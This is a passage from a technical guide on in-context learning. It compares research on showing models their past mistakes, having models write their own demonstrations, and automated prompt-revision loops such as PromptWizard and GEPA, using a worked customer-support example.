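4. In one variant, the model condenses these lessons into about five general principles.
5. The principles go into the prompt with the original correct examples, and the same prompt serves every query.

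One principle was to calculate with full precision and round only at the end. The method needs no extra labels, and the principles only have to be written once.

The largest gain was on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic. GPT-4 rose from 72.05% to 79.55% with the detailed lessons and to 78.60% with the condensed ones. GPT-4-turbo started at 83.40% and scored 83.60% with the detailed lessons but 80.00% with the condensed ones. The changes in maths were small. GPT-4 went from 93.6% to 94.2% on GSM8K, while Claude 2 fell from 84.3% to 82.7%.

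LEAP sometimes failed because its principles were too narrow. It lowered Gemini Pro's score by up to 4.6 points on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's principles were long, repetitive and tied to the examples they came from. In preliminary tests, open-source models wrote useful principles but did not follow them, and LEAP did not improve their results.

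Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes*, drew lessons from many more mistakes and chose which lessons to use for each query. A stronger "teacher" model, GPT-4-Turbo, explained mistakes that a weaker "student" had made on training questions. Software grouped the mistakes by cause, such as overlooking a detail, and the teacher wrote some principles for the whole task. For each query, the system retrieved lessons from similar questions in each group.

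Adding these principles to a prompt with ordinary worked examples raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average over seven benchmarks from 61.1% to 63.6%. Without worked examples, the principles raised it from 55.3% to 59.6%, still below the 61.1% achieved with worked examples alone. Some of the benefit probably came from the stronger teacher's knowledge. Sun and colleagues also found that too many lessons lowered accuracy. A company that already has someone to read the model's mistakes can write such principles by hand, and the refund rule above took only one sentence.

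### Matching a query to the model's past mistakes

*The Value of Being Wrong* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) introduces SMILE, a method for models that answer questions about images. SMILE stores a model's mistakes and retrieves the ones the model seems about to repeat. The model first answers every question in a labelled collection several times, and SMILE stores the questions where the most common answer was wrong, with both the wrong and the right answer. For each new query, the model gives a provisional answer, and SMILE looks for stored questions where the model wrongly gave a similar answer.

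For example, suppose the provisional answer is that a building is made of brick. SMILE might retrieve a picture of a concrete building that the model once called brick. The prompt shows this picture among a few "tricky examples", after some correct examples with similar images. So the past mistake determines which example is included, and the right answer to that example contradicts the provisional answer. PromptWizard, an automatic tool for revising prompts, also uses failure cases.

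Showing wrong answers alongside right ones works best when a model repeats its mistakes. In classification tasks such as naming bird species, 94.2% of the wrong answers on new images repeated a confusion the model had already made on the labelled collection. For open-ended questions the share was 3.0%, so SMILE compares the meanings of answers instead of looking for exact matches.

Across four benchmarks and four models, SMILE scored an average of 3.09 points higher than the best earlier method. Zhao and Yu took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. Their comparison of different versions of SMILE is better evidence. On general-knowledge questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.16% with only similar images, 42.86% with random past mistakes added, and 47.80% with matched mistakes added. On bird species, the scores were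 81.18%, 81.23% and 82.55%. Adding difficult examples without matching them therefore made little difference on either test.

Contrastive decoding, in the version by Peng and colleagues described earlier, keeps the wrong examples in a separate run of the model. It chooses the answer by

final score = correct score + α × (correct score − mismatched score)

where α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1 and random demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B's average over seven tasks rose from 77.6% to 79.4%. With demonstrations similar to the query, the gain was only 0.7 points. Like calibration, the method needs token probabilities.

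### Why the results differ

Part of the gain that Chia and colleagues reported may be due to a weak baseline. Their ordinary prompt scored 69.2% on GSM8K. With other correct demonstrations and sometimes other versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, Zhang and colleagues got 76.4%, Sun and colleagues 77.1% and Liang and colleagues 77.7%. The contrastive prompt's 79.0% is one to three points above those scores. On two easier maths datasets, Chia and colleagues' worked solutions also did worse than prompts that showed only the final answers. This is surprising for maths problems and suggests a fault in the baseline's format or scoring, as in the GSM8K experiments described earlier.

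It is unclear how realistic a wrong answer should be. Chia and colleagues compared five kinds of faulty reasoning. Coherent reasoning with logical mistakes, the most realistic kind, raised the average over GSM8K and Bamboogle by 5.8 points, while shuffled numbers and names raised it by 11.6. If the model were learning which mistakes to avoid, realistic ones should have helped more, since GPT-3.5-Turbo was unlikely to make shuffling errors such as saying that James posts 624 pages a week and 12 a year. The shuffled text may have helped in another way, such as by drawing attention to the order of the steps. SMILE provides the best evidence that real mistakes help, but only for mistakes that match the query.

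A model's real wrong answers are also often long and contain several errors at once, according to *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026). Its method therefore uses a stronger model to rewrite each one as a short answer that keeps the wrong result and makes one specific error obvious. In the refund prompt, "Each charger cost £12" makes the error obvious in four words.

Clear marking matters because models readily copy uncorrected wrong answers. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues put wrong answers in the conversation before a question, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did up to 38% worse on maths and 40% worse on coding. Performance fell further as repeated mistakes rose from one to five. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), a single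 demonstration that followed the wrong rule was enough to mislead small models. When such a demonstration changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong on one task, the new answer followed the wrong rule 81% of the time.

Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested how unmarked wrong labels affect decision models, the kind Song and colleagues used to rate candidates, when examples are retrieved for each query. When 30% of the pool had plausible but wrong labels, accuracy fell by 7.0 points on one model and by an average of 12.6 on six others. On the first model, giving examples wrong labels lowered accuracy by 13.1 points more than deleting them, so the wrong labels did harm beyond the loss of the right ones. The effect was much larger than Min and colleagues found for random labels, probably because a model relies more on an example's label when the example closely resembles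 the query.

Labeling each mistake with a heading such as "Wrong answer:" and putting the right answer to the same question directly after it makes this kind of copying less likely. Liang and colleagues labeled the failure as a negative example and told the model to avoid its mistakes, but they gave it no correction to compare with the failure. Alazraki and colleagues put the right answer last, which may also help because of recency bias, while Chia and colleagues put it first.

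Model strength affects the gain from wrong answers in more than one way. The strongest models in Alazraki and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B and WizardLM, gained only 1.5 and 0.2 points on GSM8K when shown wrong answers, partly because they already solved more than 91% of the problems. A weak model has more room to improve, but it may copy the mistake or fail to follow the advice, as the open-source models did with LEAP. The commercial models in these tests of marked mistakes all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how marked mistakes affect the models of late 2026.

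The studies also used different numbers of examples. Liang and colleagues had room for only two, so each failure took the place of one of two correct examples. Alazraki and colleagues added eight wrong answers and kept all eight right ones. On bird species, SMILE worked best with four past mistakes and eight similar images, and accuracy eventually fell as the prompt grew.

Lengthening a prompt can raise or lower accuracy regardless of what the added text shows. The extra right answers in Alazraki and colleagues' experiment improved most models' accuracy on GSM8K. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random demonstrations with much longer retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.10% to 26.50%. Using fewer retrieved demonstrations, to match the original prompt's length, brought it back to about 68%. Comparing a short prompt of right answers with a longer one that has both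 right and wrong answers therefore can't show whether the wrong answers or the extra length changed the accuracy.

### Testing a mix

For the refund task, the company should start with mistakes that its current model has actually made, since a wrong answer that the model would never give wastes space. A person should check each one, shorten it to a single error, and write the right answer below it. The company can then run four prompts on the same 400 validation orders. The results might look like these invented ones:

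| Demonstrations | Correct refunds out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Four right answers | 336 |
| The same four, each with a marked wrong answer | 356 |
| Seven right answers, about the same length | 354 |
| Four right answers and the refund rule in one sentence | 366 |

The second prompt, which includes wrong answers, gets 20 more refunds right than the first. But a longer prompt without any mistakes, in the third row, does almost as well, so comparing only the first two rows would give the wrong answers too much credit. The rule does best and adds the least text, so here the company should keep the rule and drop the wrong answers. The wrong answers would have been worth keeping if the second prompt had clearly beaten both the third and the fourth.

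The company should also sort the remaining errors by type. If full-price refunds become more common after the prompt includes one, the model is copying the mistake. If they become rarer but the model starts to subtract discounts from orders that had none, it has over-corrected. Adding an order without a discount to the demonstrations would then help. The validation set also needs plenty of these orders, or the company will miss this second kind of error.

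Small tests can reliably detect only large differences. Bodner estimated that tests of 100 to 200 items rank two designs correctly 79–97% of the time when one is much better, but only 56–64% when they are nearly equal. With 400 orders, the company should use the paired comparison described earlier and treat a lead of a few refunds as a tie. If the prompts tie, it should choose the one without wrong answers, which is shorter and gives the model no wrong answers to copy.

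A company that saves a model's wrong answers may not need to collect new ones as soon as it changes models. When Zhao and Yu gave five vision models mistakes collected from one another, accuracy changed by less than two points in every case. The company can therefore reasonably start with the old mistakes and add new ones as people find them.

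## Having a model write the examples

A model can write the right answers in a prompt as well as the wrong ones. This saves work when a company has few labelled messages, or has answers but no written reasoning to go with them. How far the company can trust the result depends on how much of each example the model supplied:

| The model writes | People or records supply | A program can check | A program can't check |
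|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning | The input and the right answer | Whether the reasoning reaches the right answer | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| The reasoning and the answer | The input | Whether repeated attempts agree | Whether the agreed answer is right |
| The whole example | At most a few seed examples | Agreement, and whether examples repeat one another | Whether the answer is right, or whether a customer would ever write such a message |

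The refund task fits the first row, because past orders show what staff refunded but not how they calculated it. A year of unlabelled mail fits the second row, and a new product that nobody has complained about yet fits the third.

### Reasoning for a known answer

In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues named the usual method "reinforced in-context learning." The model solves questions that have known answers and writes out its reasoning. The developer then puts only the attempts that reach the right answer in the prompt. The random-search experiments on BIG-Bench Hard described earlier used demonstrations of this kind, and DSPy, a framework for building prompts, automates a similar procedure.

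Another variant gives the model the right answer and asks it to fill in the reasoning. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) uses this variant because it needs only one attempt per question. However, a model can write an argument for almost any given answer, so checking the final answer no longer filters out much bad reasoning.

Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, compared these options on 16 BIG-Bench Hard tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 75 labelled examples per task:

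| Demonstrations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 75, answers only | 74.2% |
| All 75, with the model's reasoning, right or wrong | 74.1% |
| All 75, with reasoning filled in from the known answer | 78.7% |
| Only those the model solved correctly, with its reasoning | 79.6% |

Examples with unfiltered reasoning worked no better than examples with no reasoning. Removing the failures raised accuracy by 5.5 points, even though it left fewer examples. Filtered reasoning had a small lead over filled-in reasoning, which came from one task, closing brackets in the right order, where filtered reasoning scored 55.5% and filled-in reasoning scored 24.5%. The two scored about the same on the other 15 tasks. Filtered reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. In tracking objects through a series of swaps, accuracy was 76.0% with answers only and 62.3% with filtered reasoning.

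Wan and colleagues' method, BRIDGE, improves the reasoning in rounds. In each round, it searches for a small subset of the filtered examples that scores well, has the model solve all the training questions again with that subset in the prompt, and filters the new solutions. Two rounds raised the average to 87.1% and the score on the tracking task to 97.0%. Repeating the generation without the search reached only 82.4%.

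A right answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was right. In the refund task, suppose that the model refunds the full price on an order that had no discount. The answer is correct, but the same method fails on the next order with £6 off. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, built a stricter filter for such cases:

1. The model solves a problem and also writes its reasoning as a short program.
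2. The filter finds three other problems with the same structure.
3. A model changes only the values in the program to fit each of these problems, and a computer runs it.
4. The example stays in the pool if enough of the runs give the right answer.

Across four models, checking only the answer kept 86–93% of the maths examples, while the stricter filter kept 52–57%. Qwen2.5-7B scored almost the same on GSM8K with either filter. On a harder version of GSM8K, with two extra conditions in each problem, the stricter filter raised the model's score from 58.1% to 65.3%.

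This gain depended on the number of similar problems used in each check. With five instead of three, Qwen2.5-7B did worse than with the plain answer check on all five maths tests. Ye and colleagues suggest that a tougher check leaves too little variety. A company that tries this filter should use its own validation set to choose the number.

### Answers to real questions

Without known answers to check a model's examples against, its mistakes can enter the prompt unnoticed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, found that choosing examples similar to the query makes this problem worse. They had a GPT-3 model solve 600 arithmetic problems step by step without demonstrations, and it got 128 wrong. They then retried those 128 with eight other problems and the model's own solutions to them in each prompt. The model still failed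 on 46.9% when the eight were similar to the query, and on 25.8% when they were chosen at random.

In one query, the question was how long a chef would need to cook the rest of some potatoes. The similar examples had the same question about other potatoes, but their solutions all gave the time for the whole batch, and the model copied the mistake. On two datasets with human-written reasoning, similar examples did better than random ones, so the earlier case for retrieval assumes that somebody has checked the answers.

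Their method, Auto-CoT, therefore spreads the examples out:

1. Sort the questions into as many clusters as the prompt will have demonstrations, usually eight.
2. In each cluster, have the model solve the question nearest the centre, step by step.
3. Use the result if the question has at most 60 tokens and the reasoning at most five steps. Otherwise, move on to the next nearest question.

The length limits favour easy questions, which the model is more likely to get right. Over ten datasets, Auto-CoT averaged 71.7%, against 70.6% for human-written reasoning and 63.8% for step-by-step reasoning without demonstrations. The comparison slightly favours Auto-CoT because it used new examples for each dataset, while most of the arithmetic datasets shared one human-written set. On a test of common sense, human-written examples that gave only the answers scored 79.5%, higher than both human-written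 reasoning and Auto-CoT, which scored 74.4%.

For the message task, a company could have two or three models label its unlabelled mail and keep the messages they all label the same way. This removes errors that only some of the models make, but not errors they all make. If every model labels "third time of asking about my refund" as routine, that message will be kept with the wrong label.

### Whole examples

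In *Self-Generated In-Context Learning*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J write eight new demonstrations for each query. To classify a film review, they prompted the model with that review and then asked for a "negative" or "positive" review. The requested class became the new review's label, with no check that the two matched.

On two sets of film reviews, eight generated examples did better than up to five real ones, so the paper estimates that a generated example is worth about 0.6 real ones. But the real examples were chosen at random, while the model saw the query when it wrote the generated ones. Examples it wrote from the class name alone helped less, so part of the benefit probably came from similarity to the query, which retrieval from a pool of real examples also provides.

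To write a maths example, the model has to invent a problem that has an answer. *Synthetic Prompting* (Shao, Gong and colleagues, 2023) starts with two to eight seed examples and has the model create more in two steps. In the backward step, the model receives a topic word and a target number of reasoning steps, writes the reasoning, and then writes a question to fit it. In the forward step, the model solves that question three times from scratch, and the method keeps the example if at least two of the answers agree. After 1,000 repetitions, the method groups the remaining examples into eight clusters and selects the one with the longest reasoning from each.

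With four seeds, this raised the GSM8K score of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 73.1% to 75.3%. Eight synthesised examples chosen at random scored 73.1%, the same as the four seeds alone, so the gain came from picking the complex ones. The paper's largest gain, 15.6 points, was five more correct answers on a 32-item test.

Li, Wang and Li (2023), in *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, used a simpler procedure. The model sees the query, writes several similar questions with solutions, and then answers the query with these in the prompt. The percentages of correct answers for GPT-3.5, with reasoning in every case, were:

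| Test | No demonstrations | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.7 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 73.4 | 77.4 | 77.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 84.1 | 87.9 | 86.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.5 | 69.6 | 71.4 |

GPT-4's scores with the two kinds of demonstration also differed by no more than about a point. Weaker models did better with human-written demonstrations, partly because they struggled to write several usable questions. Similar total scores again came with different mistakes. On about 22% of GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 got the right answer with only one of the two kinds.

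### Whether flawed examples matter

GPT-3.5 sometimes answered problems correctly even when most of the examples it had written for itself were wrong. Li and colleagues inspected 40 GSM8K problems that the model had answered correctly, each with five model-written demonstrations. In 15 of them, at least three demonstrations had wrong answers. This might suggest that the model ignores the content of its examples.

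Most of these errors were shallow, however. They came from arithmetic slips, badly posed questions, or software that rounded every answer to a whole number. When Li and colleagues counted only faulty reasoning, four of the 40 prompts still had more than two flawed demonstrations. In two of those four, the model's final answer was right by luck. In the other two, or 5% of all prompts, the model reasoned correctly after seeing mostly faulty reasoning.

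The 5% is hard to interpret without the same count for problems the model got wrong. Only two of 20 sampled prompts with wrong final answers had five correct examples, compared with 13 of 20 with right answers. But a hard problem makes both the examples and the final answer more likely to be wrong, so this gap doesn't show that the bad examples caused the failures.

When Shao and colleagues had their model write questions without writing the reasoning first, five of the eight selected demonstrations were flawed, and most of those had no possible answer. Yet the GSM8K score fell only from 75.3% to 73.8%, with reasoning of nearly the same length. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no significant loss on arithmetic when half of Auto-CoT's varied examples were wrong. For these older models, then, scattered errors reduced accuracy only slightly, but several similar examples with the same error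 reduced it a lot. Bodner's retrieval experiments showed that wrong labels on messages close to the query are also harmful.

### Comparisons with human-written examples since 2025

Ye and colleagues compared human-written and model-written demonstrations on newer small models. The percentages of GSM8K problems solved, with reasoning in every case, were:

| Model | No demonstrations | Human-written | Model-written, right answers only | Model-written, stricter filter |
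|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.0 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.9 | 87.0 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 80.3 | 82.3 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.9 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 94.5 |

The model-written examples won every time, but the comparison was uneven. Every query got the same standard human-written set from 2022, while the model-written examples were chosen from a pool of thousands for their similarity to the query. Shao and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2023. The traditional human-written set scored 71.8%, their synthesised set 75.3%, and the most complex human-written problems from the GSM8K training set 77.0%, so choosing human examples well raised the score more than replacing them with synthesised ones.

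The relevance of the examples can also matter more than whether a person or a model wrote them. On date puzzles, Llama 3 8B scored 73.2% with human-written examples of such puzzles and 70.8% with no examples, but 53.6% with model-written examples drawn from a reading test. On CommonsenseQA, where the answer depends on general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 80% with either kind of example or with none, and 82.6% with the stricter filter. The message task is probably more like CommonsenseQA than like maths.

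One model can write examples for another to use. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that demonstrations from larger models also improve smaller ones on tasks that require a long series of decisions. Cheng and colleagues' maths results were similar, although DeepSeek-R1's long solutions lowered the scores of the reasoning models described earlier. None of these experiments used a leading model of late 2026. Such a model can surely write better examples than GPT-3.5 could, but it may also benefit less from them.

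### The usual faults

A model tends to repeat the same few examples when it chooses what to write. Li and colleagues inspected 32 programming problems and found that, for 17 of them, the first two generated examples included the same simple exercise. When Shao and colleagues had a model write problems without giving it topic words, five of the eight they selected were about discounts or tax.

Using several models may not add much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that each model repeats itself and that different models give similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the results fell into two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that a similarity score means little without a baseline, since any set of answers to one narrow request will have a lot in common. For a company, the obvious baseline is the similarity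 among its real messages.

Generated examples also tend to be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had models write new versions of two reading tests. The items were often valid, but they were easier for models than the human-written originals. This is a good reason to keep synthesised messages out of the validation set. In a prompt, easy examples can mislead the model about the task. Li and colleagues suspected this had happened when GPT-3.5 began to oversimplify its programs after seeing more of its own short ones.

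Asking for harder examples brings back the risk of wrong answers. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) acknowledges that some of its generated problems are probably ambiguous or wrongly answered, and that some use unnatural language. Shao and colleagues checked 25 examples from each method and found errors in 8% of those written backward and forward, and in 24% of those written by imitating the seed questions.

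Finally, generated texts can differ from real ones. *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2026) compared the embeddings of generated texts and found many at the edges of their class or inside another. Keeping only those near real examples improved classifiers trained on them, mostly when there were only ten real examples per class. A study in the review *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025) found that showing the generator a few real texts raised one classifier's macro F1 by an average of 10.6% over ten tasks. Both results concern training data, but the same precautions are likely to help with examples used in prompts.

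### Filtering 40 drafted messages

Suppose the company wants more borderline messages, such as calm reports of danger and angry complaints about trifles. It has a model draft 20 urgent and 20 non-urgent ones, with a prompt like this:

```
Write one message that a customer might send to our support chat.
Product: phone charger
What has happened: it smells of burning when plugged in
Tone: relaxed, in no hurry
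Label: urgent
Match the style of the real messages below, but don't reuse their wording.
```

[six messages from the candidate pool]
```

The product, event and tone change with each draft, which reduces repetition. Stating the event first, like writing the reasoning before the question, gives the label a definite basis. The 40 drafts then go through three checks. All the numbers here are invented for illustration:

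| Check | Drafts removed | Drafts left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 |
| Label agreement | 10 | 30 |
| Duplication | 10 | 20 |
| Realism | 8 | 12 |

**Label agreement.** A second model labels each draft from the written definition, without seeing the intended label. Its label matches the intended one on 24. Two colleagues independently label the other 16, since deleting them would leave mainly easy messages. They agree with each other on six, and the company keeps these with the colleagues' label, which differs from the intended one in two cases. They disagree on ten, such as "Parcel's a day late, bit annoying as I'd hoped to wrap it tonight." The company drops these from the set but uses them to improve its definition of "urgent".

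**Duplication.** The company takes random groups of 30 real messages and measures how similar each message is to its nearest neighbour in the group. Only 5% of the real messages have a similarity above 0.80, compared with 14 of the 30 drafts, including "No hurry, but my charger gets too hot to hold" and "Not urgent, but my charger is too hot to touch". These 14 drafts form four clusters, and keeping one draft from each cluster removes ten.

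**Realism.** A colleague who reads support mail every day gets the 20 remaining drafts mixed with 20 real messages, and marks those that don't seem to come from a customer. The colleague marks eight drafts, such as "I wish to raise a potentially time-sensitive concern", and three real messages. The company removes the eight drafts, though the three mistakes suggest that a few of them were probably fine. The colleague then labels the other 12 drafts, because so far only a model has judged most of them. In this example, the colleague's labels all match the existing ones.

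The 12 remaining examples go into the candidate pool, marked as synthesised, and are compared with real messages using a validation set of real mail. If the zero-shot prompt already gets nine of the 12 right, only the other three are likely to help much.

Three people have spent time on 40 drafts to get 12 usable messages. The company has a year of mail on file, so it would do better to spend that time labelling real messages that two models disagree on, since those need no check for realism. Having a model draft messages is more useful for a product that has no mail yet, or for a danger that customers have reported only once or twice.

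## Improving instructions and examples through critique and synthesis

A model can also revise a prompt through a critique-and-synthesis loop. It answers labelled examples with the current prompt, criticises the prompt in light of the mistakes, and writes a new instruction, new examples or both. The loop repeats until it reaches its limit on rounds or model calls. A support team does the same by hand when it reads the burning charger message and adds a sentence about danger. Automating this saves time when there are hundreds of mistakes to read. But a rewrite that corrects the answer to one message can make the answers to three others wrong, so the quality of the final prompt depends heavily on how the loop tests its changes.

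### How PromptWizard works

Agarwal, Magazine and colleagues (2025), in *PromptWizard*, describe a loop from Microsoft Research India that revises both the instruction and the examples, using only 25 labelled training examples:

1. The model reads a description of the task and a few "thinking styles", such as "How can I simplify the problem?", and writes nine variations of the instruction.
2. It answers five training examples with each variation, and PromptWizard keeps the variation with the best score.
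3. The model criticises that variation and rewrites it. Steps 1 to 3 run three times.
4. PromptWizard draws 25 training examples at random, and the model answers them one at a time until it has got enough of them wrong, usually three or five. If there are too few failure cases, random examples make up the number.
5. The model criticises these examples and writes new ones. It then criticises the instruction with the new examples in view, and rewrites that too. This step also runs three times.
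6. The model writes out the reasoning for each example and checks the examples for errors.
7. It adds a list of the skills the task needs and an expert persona, such as an experienced maths teacher.

The failure cases that Agarwal and colleagues call "negative examples" are correct demonstrations, since each comes with its right answer. A bigger concern is that PromptWizard measures accuracy only in step 2. In the published pseudocode, it never compares a rewritten instruction or a new example with the version it replaces.

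### One failure case in a round

Suppose that the first three steps have produced this instruction for the message task:

```
Sort each customer message as "urgent" or "not urgent".
Imagine that nobody replies until the next working day.
Answer "urgent" if the customer would be unhappy to wait.
```

PromptWizard draws its 25 messages, and the model labels "No rush at all, but should the charger smell of burning?" as "not urgent". The message becomes a failure case, with the right label attached. Step 5 and the reasoning in step 6 might then go like this (the texts are invented):

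| Step | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Criticism of the examples | Every customer who reports a danger sounds alarmed. There is no calm report of a serious fault. |
| New example | "Whenever you have a minute: the plug on my heater has gone brown and soft." Label: urgent |
| Criticism of the instruction | It ties urgency to the customer's patience, but a patient customer can still be in danger. |
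| New instruction | Answer "urgent" if waiting until the next working day could cause harm or loss, however patient the customer sounds. |
| Reasoning for the new example | A brown, soft plug is overheating and could start a fire. The customer is in no hurry, but the danger is immediate. |

The heater message has now replaced the charger message. The new instruction covers many other calm reports of danger. It may also be too broad, because "loss" could include a customer's 50p voucher expiring tonight. PromptWizard wouldn't detect this, since it doesn't recheck the messages that the old instruction got right.

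The check in step 6 is also weak, because the same model that misjudged the charger message judges the new example. A company using such a tool should have an employee read every example in the finished prompt.

### What PromptWizard's results support

Agarwal and colleagues tested different parts of the loop on the school maths problems of GSM8K:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuned alone (steps 1 to 3) | 62% |
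| Instruction and examples tuned, but no examples in the prompt | 83% |
| The same, with real examples in the prompt | 86% |
| The same, with synthesised examples | 88% |
| Real examples with reasoning | 90% |
| Synthesised examples with reasoning | 95% |

The largest gain, 21 points, came before the prompt contained any examples. The examples seem to have been most useful for rewriting the instruction. Replacing real examples with synthesised ones added two points without reasoning and five with it.

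However, the starting score of 62% is suspiciously low. The final score matches the paper's result for GPT-4, yet the much weaker GPT-3.5 scored 73% on GSM8K with no examples in Li and colleagues' experiments, described earlier. The first version may have lost marks because it formatted its answers wrongly or gave them without any working.

A second ablation in the paper, which removes one part at a time, is hard to reconcile with the first. The full prompt scored 95.4%. Without the written reasoning it scored 45.9%, although synthesised examples without reasoning scored 88% in the first ablation. Removing critique and synthesis lowered the score by 4.5 points, which is the best evidence that they help. Removing mutation and scoring lowered it by only 0.2 points, or 2.3 on Ethos, a hate-speech detection test.

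The small effect of scoring is not surprising, because an accuracy of 80% measured on five examples has a standard error of 18 points. If two instructions have true accuracies of 80% and 60%, and each is tested on a separate batch of five examples, the worse one will score at least as high as the better one 36% of the time.

The paper also gives two different scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo with PromptWizard on GSM8K. A table comparing prompt-tuning tools lists 90%, while a table comparing models lists 75.6%, against 57.1% without PromptWizard. If the lower score is right, PromptWizard did no better than the ordinary worked examples in three studies described earlier, which scored 76–78% on versions of the same model. The 57.1% matches the figure OpenAI published for GPT-3.5 in 2023, so it is probably not from a new run. For GPT-4, the paper reports a smaller gain, from 92% to 95.4%.

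None of these experiments shows whether failure cases make better examples than other real ones. The "real examples" in the first ablation are failure cases topped up with random examples. If a model gets 90% of the training problems right, a draw of 25 contains two or three failures on average, and fewer than five about nine times in ten, so many of the examples would be ordinary ones. A fair test would run the same loop twice, once starting from failure cases and once from the same number of examples that the model got right. The SMILE image experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt that failure cases are better, since adding past mistakes without matching them to the query made little difference.

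The published prompts also have faults that someone reading them would quickly notice. All three synthesised examples for Ethos are labelled as hate speech, and the first four examples for PubMedQA, a test about medical research, all have the answer "yes". A prompt for the message task would have the same fault if all its examples were labelled urgent. GPT-4 still scored 89.4% on Ethos, so the fault was not disastrous there.

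### What other loops change

DSPy, the framework for building prompts, uses the model's successes instead of its failures. Its bootstrapping procedure takes the model's correct solutions, including their intermediate steps, as demonstrations and chooses among them by random search. The charger message could become a demonstration only if the model labelled it correctly at least once.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPRO, a method for tuning systems that call a model several times, for example once to write a search query and again to answer from the results. MIPRO tunes the instruction and the demonstrations for each call. With Llama 3 8B, it beat the other methods on five of seven systems, by up to 13%. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes the current version, MIPROv2, which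 builds demonstrations from successful runs, has a model propose instructions, and searches for a good combination of the two. The search relies on validation scores, which don't show why a combination failed.

In *SIPDO*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) have the model write its own test cases. It chooses an answer first, writes a question to fit, and makes each new question harder than the last. When the current prompt fails, the model explains the failure and revises the instruction. The loop moves on only when the revised prompt gets that question and every earlier one right. It ends after ten levels of difficulty, or 25 for two of the tasks.

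On six reasoning tasks, SIPDO averaged 89.1% with GPT-4o, level with the best earlier method (89.2%), and 87.3% with GPT-4o-mini, two points ahead of that method. When the synthesised questions stayed easy instead of getting harder, GPT-4o scored only 73.7%, below the 81.5% it got with an untuned prompt that simply asked it to reason step by step. Requiring a perfect score also makes wrong labels dangerous, since the instruction must then be changed to fit even a single mislabelled question. For the exam questions of MMLU, three model reviewers had to approve each new question.

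BRIDGE, covered in the previous section, changes only the examples. To find a small, effective set, it fits a statistical model that predicts a set's accuracy from the examples it contains, then uses the predictions to choose the next set to test. Wan and colleagues found that fewer than 20 well-chosen examples did almost as well as all 42 on one task. The training examples can also serve as the validation set, which requires fewer labeled examples but increases the risk of overfitting.

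GEPA, the tool that Hu and Tang tested, changes only the instruction. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe each round as follows:

1. GEPA picks one of its existing prompts and runs it on three training examples.
2. A model reads the inputs, the outputs, the scores and any comments from the scoring program, such as a list of documents that the system failed to find. It then rewrites the instruction.
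3. The new prompt runs on the same three examples. If its score is higher, GEPA tests it on the whole validation set and adds it to the stock of prompts.

GEPA picks the next prompt to revise at random from those that do best on at least one validation example, favouring those that do best on many. In the message task, it might keep the prompt that best handles calm reports of danger, even if another prompt has a higher overall score. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3, compared with 54.9 for always revising the top-scoring prompt.

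The loops compare as follows:

| Loop | What it changes | What guides the change | What it tests the change on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptWizard | Instruction and examples | Written criticism | Five examples, in the first stage only |
| DSPy bootstrapping | Examples | Right or wrong answers | Validation set |
| MIPROv2 | Instruction and examples | Scores | Validation set |
| SIPDO | Instruction | Written criticism | All synthesised questions so far |
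| BRIDGE | Examples and their reasoning | Scores | Validation set |
| GEPA | Instruction | Written criticism and scoring comments | Three examples, then the validation set |

### Whether to tune the instruction or the examples

Wan and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers had put too much effort into instructions. In the experiments that also tested random search, they gave each method 32 evaluations on the validation set. ProTeGi, in which a stronger model criticises the mistakes and revises the instruction, was the best method overall for instructions. The table gives average percentage accuracy on held-out problems. The untuned instruction was "Let's think step by step", and the searched examples came from random search.

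| Model and test | Untuned, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Tuned, random examples | Untuned, searched examples | Tuned, searched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, BIG-Bench Hard | 60.3 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.1 | 65.9 | 72.7 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, BIG-Bench Hard | 75.1 | 80.4 | 82.4 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
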